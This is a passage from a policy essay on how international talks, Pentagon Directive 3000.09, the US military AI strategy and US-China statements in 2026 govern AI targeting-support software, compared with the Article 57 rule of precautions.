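Armed forces might adopt such measures voluntarily, but a rule would better protect officers who are under pressure for more targets. The longest-running attempt to write one is under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

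The GGE on LAWS worked from a draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), which restates that anyone using autonomous weapons must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, and includes the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft covers only autonomous weapons, so it does not apply to Brandt's software, which does not attack anything until she approves.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the group's chair moved the phrase from the part on existing international humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. The move narrowed the phrase's reach further. If the phrase had stayed, a lawyer could more easily have argued that the law already requires such judgement in every attack, including the ones Brandt approves.

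The ICRC (2026) commented on the group's draft final report, which the UN disarmament office, UNODA, dates 7 July. According to the ICRC, the draft prohibited using these weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. It also called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and set out specific measures for human judgement and control. Most of this would help Brandt if it applied to her software.

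On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the group's progress (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Løvold calls it heavily watered down (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

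The review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with the text. According to Løvold, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support at the start of the week. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

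The experts will do this in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide afterwards whether the result is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference placed no new obligation on Brandt's army. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it. Both reactions are understandable, since the talks will continue but any member can still block a binding rule.

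Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for governments that want rules for decision support: add it to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or rely on general rules and take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political will. After November, the first option looks unpromising, because it would give governments that already resist rules on autonomous weapons another subject to disagree about.

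### US policy and the statements with China

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 edition requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous weapons include those whose software points out or ranks targets while an operator chooses among them, so the directive covers some decision support. But it excludes systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't appear to cover planning software such as Maven, which launches nothing itself, even when that software supplies the target for a missile that the directive covers.

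The directive binds only the Pentagon's own staff, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's definitions need an update because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Clearer definitions would be useful, but they would help Brandt only if they also brought stand-alone targeting software under the directive.

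The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy covers decision support and promises AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes. It is mainly a plan for adopting AI quickly, and it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems. That priority makes it harder for a commander to justify a cap on the number of targets.

In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues quote its promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Giving commanders options is welcome, but the options could differ only in timing, such as three bombings half an hour apart. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection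 of civilians. A good question to add would be whether commanders ever see the plans that were discarded.

The broadest language came from the meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's account said AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Taken literally, this covers decision support as well as weapons. But Voice of America (November 2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, which Captain Ortiz's 20 seconds of involvement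 would satisfy.

The table compares these texts with the much older rule of precautions.

| | Reaches decision support? | Binds anyone? | Requires a range of options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN experts' text, 2026 | No, only autonomous weapons | No | No |
| UN review conference mandate, November 2026 | No | Only sets the experts' task; legal form still open | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | Partly, when it is built into a weapon | The Pentagon | No |
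| US military AI strategy, January 2026 | Yes | The Pentagon, as an internal plan | No |
| US-China statements, November 2026 | Yes, in Bessent's version | No | No |
| Rule of precautions, Article 57 | Yes, whatever tool the attacker uses | Parties to the treaty, and other states as far as it is customary law | Indirectly, by requiring attackers to look for less harmful means and targets |

Only one rule in the table requires an attacker to look for alternatives. It dates from 1977, long before targeting screens like Brandt's existed, and doesn't specify how to present the alternatives to her. Her army could refuse to buy any software that proposes a strike without also showing the least harmful feasible plan it has found and the option of waiting.
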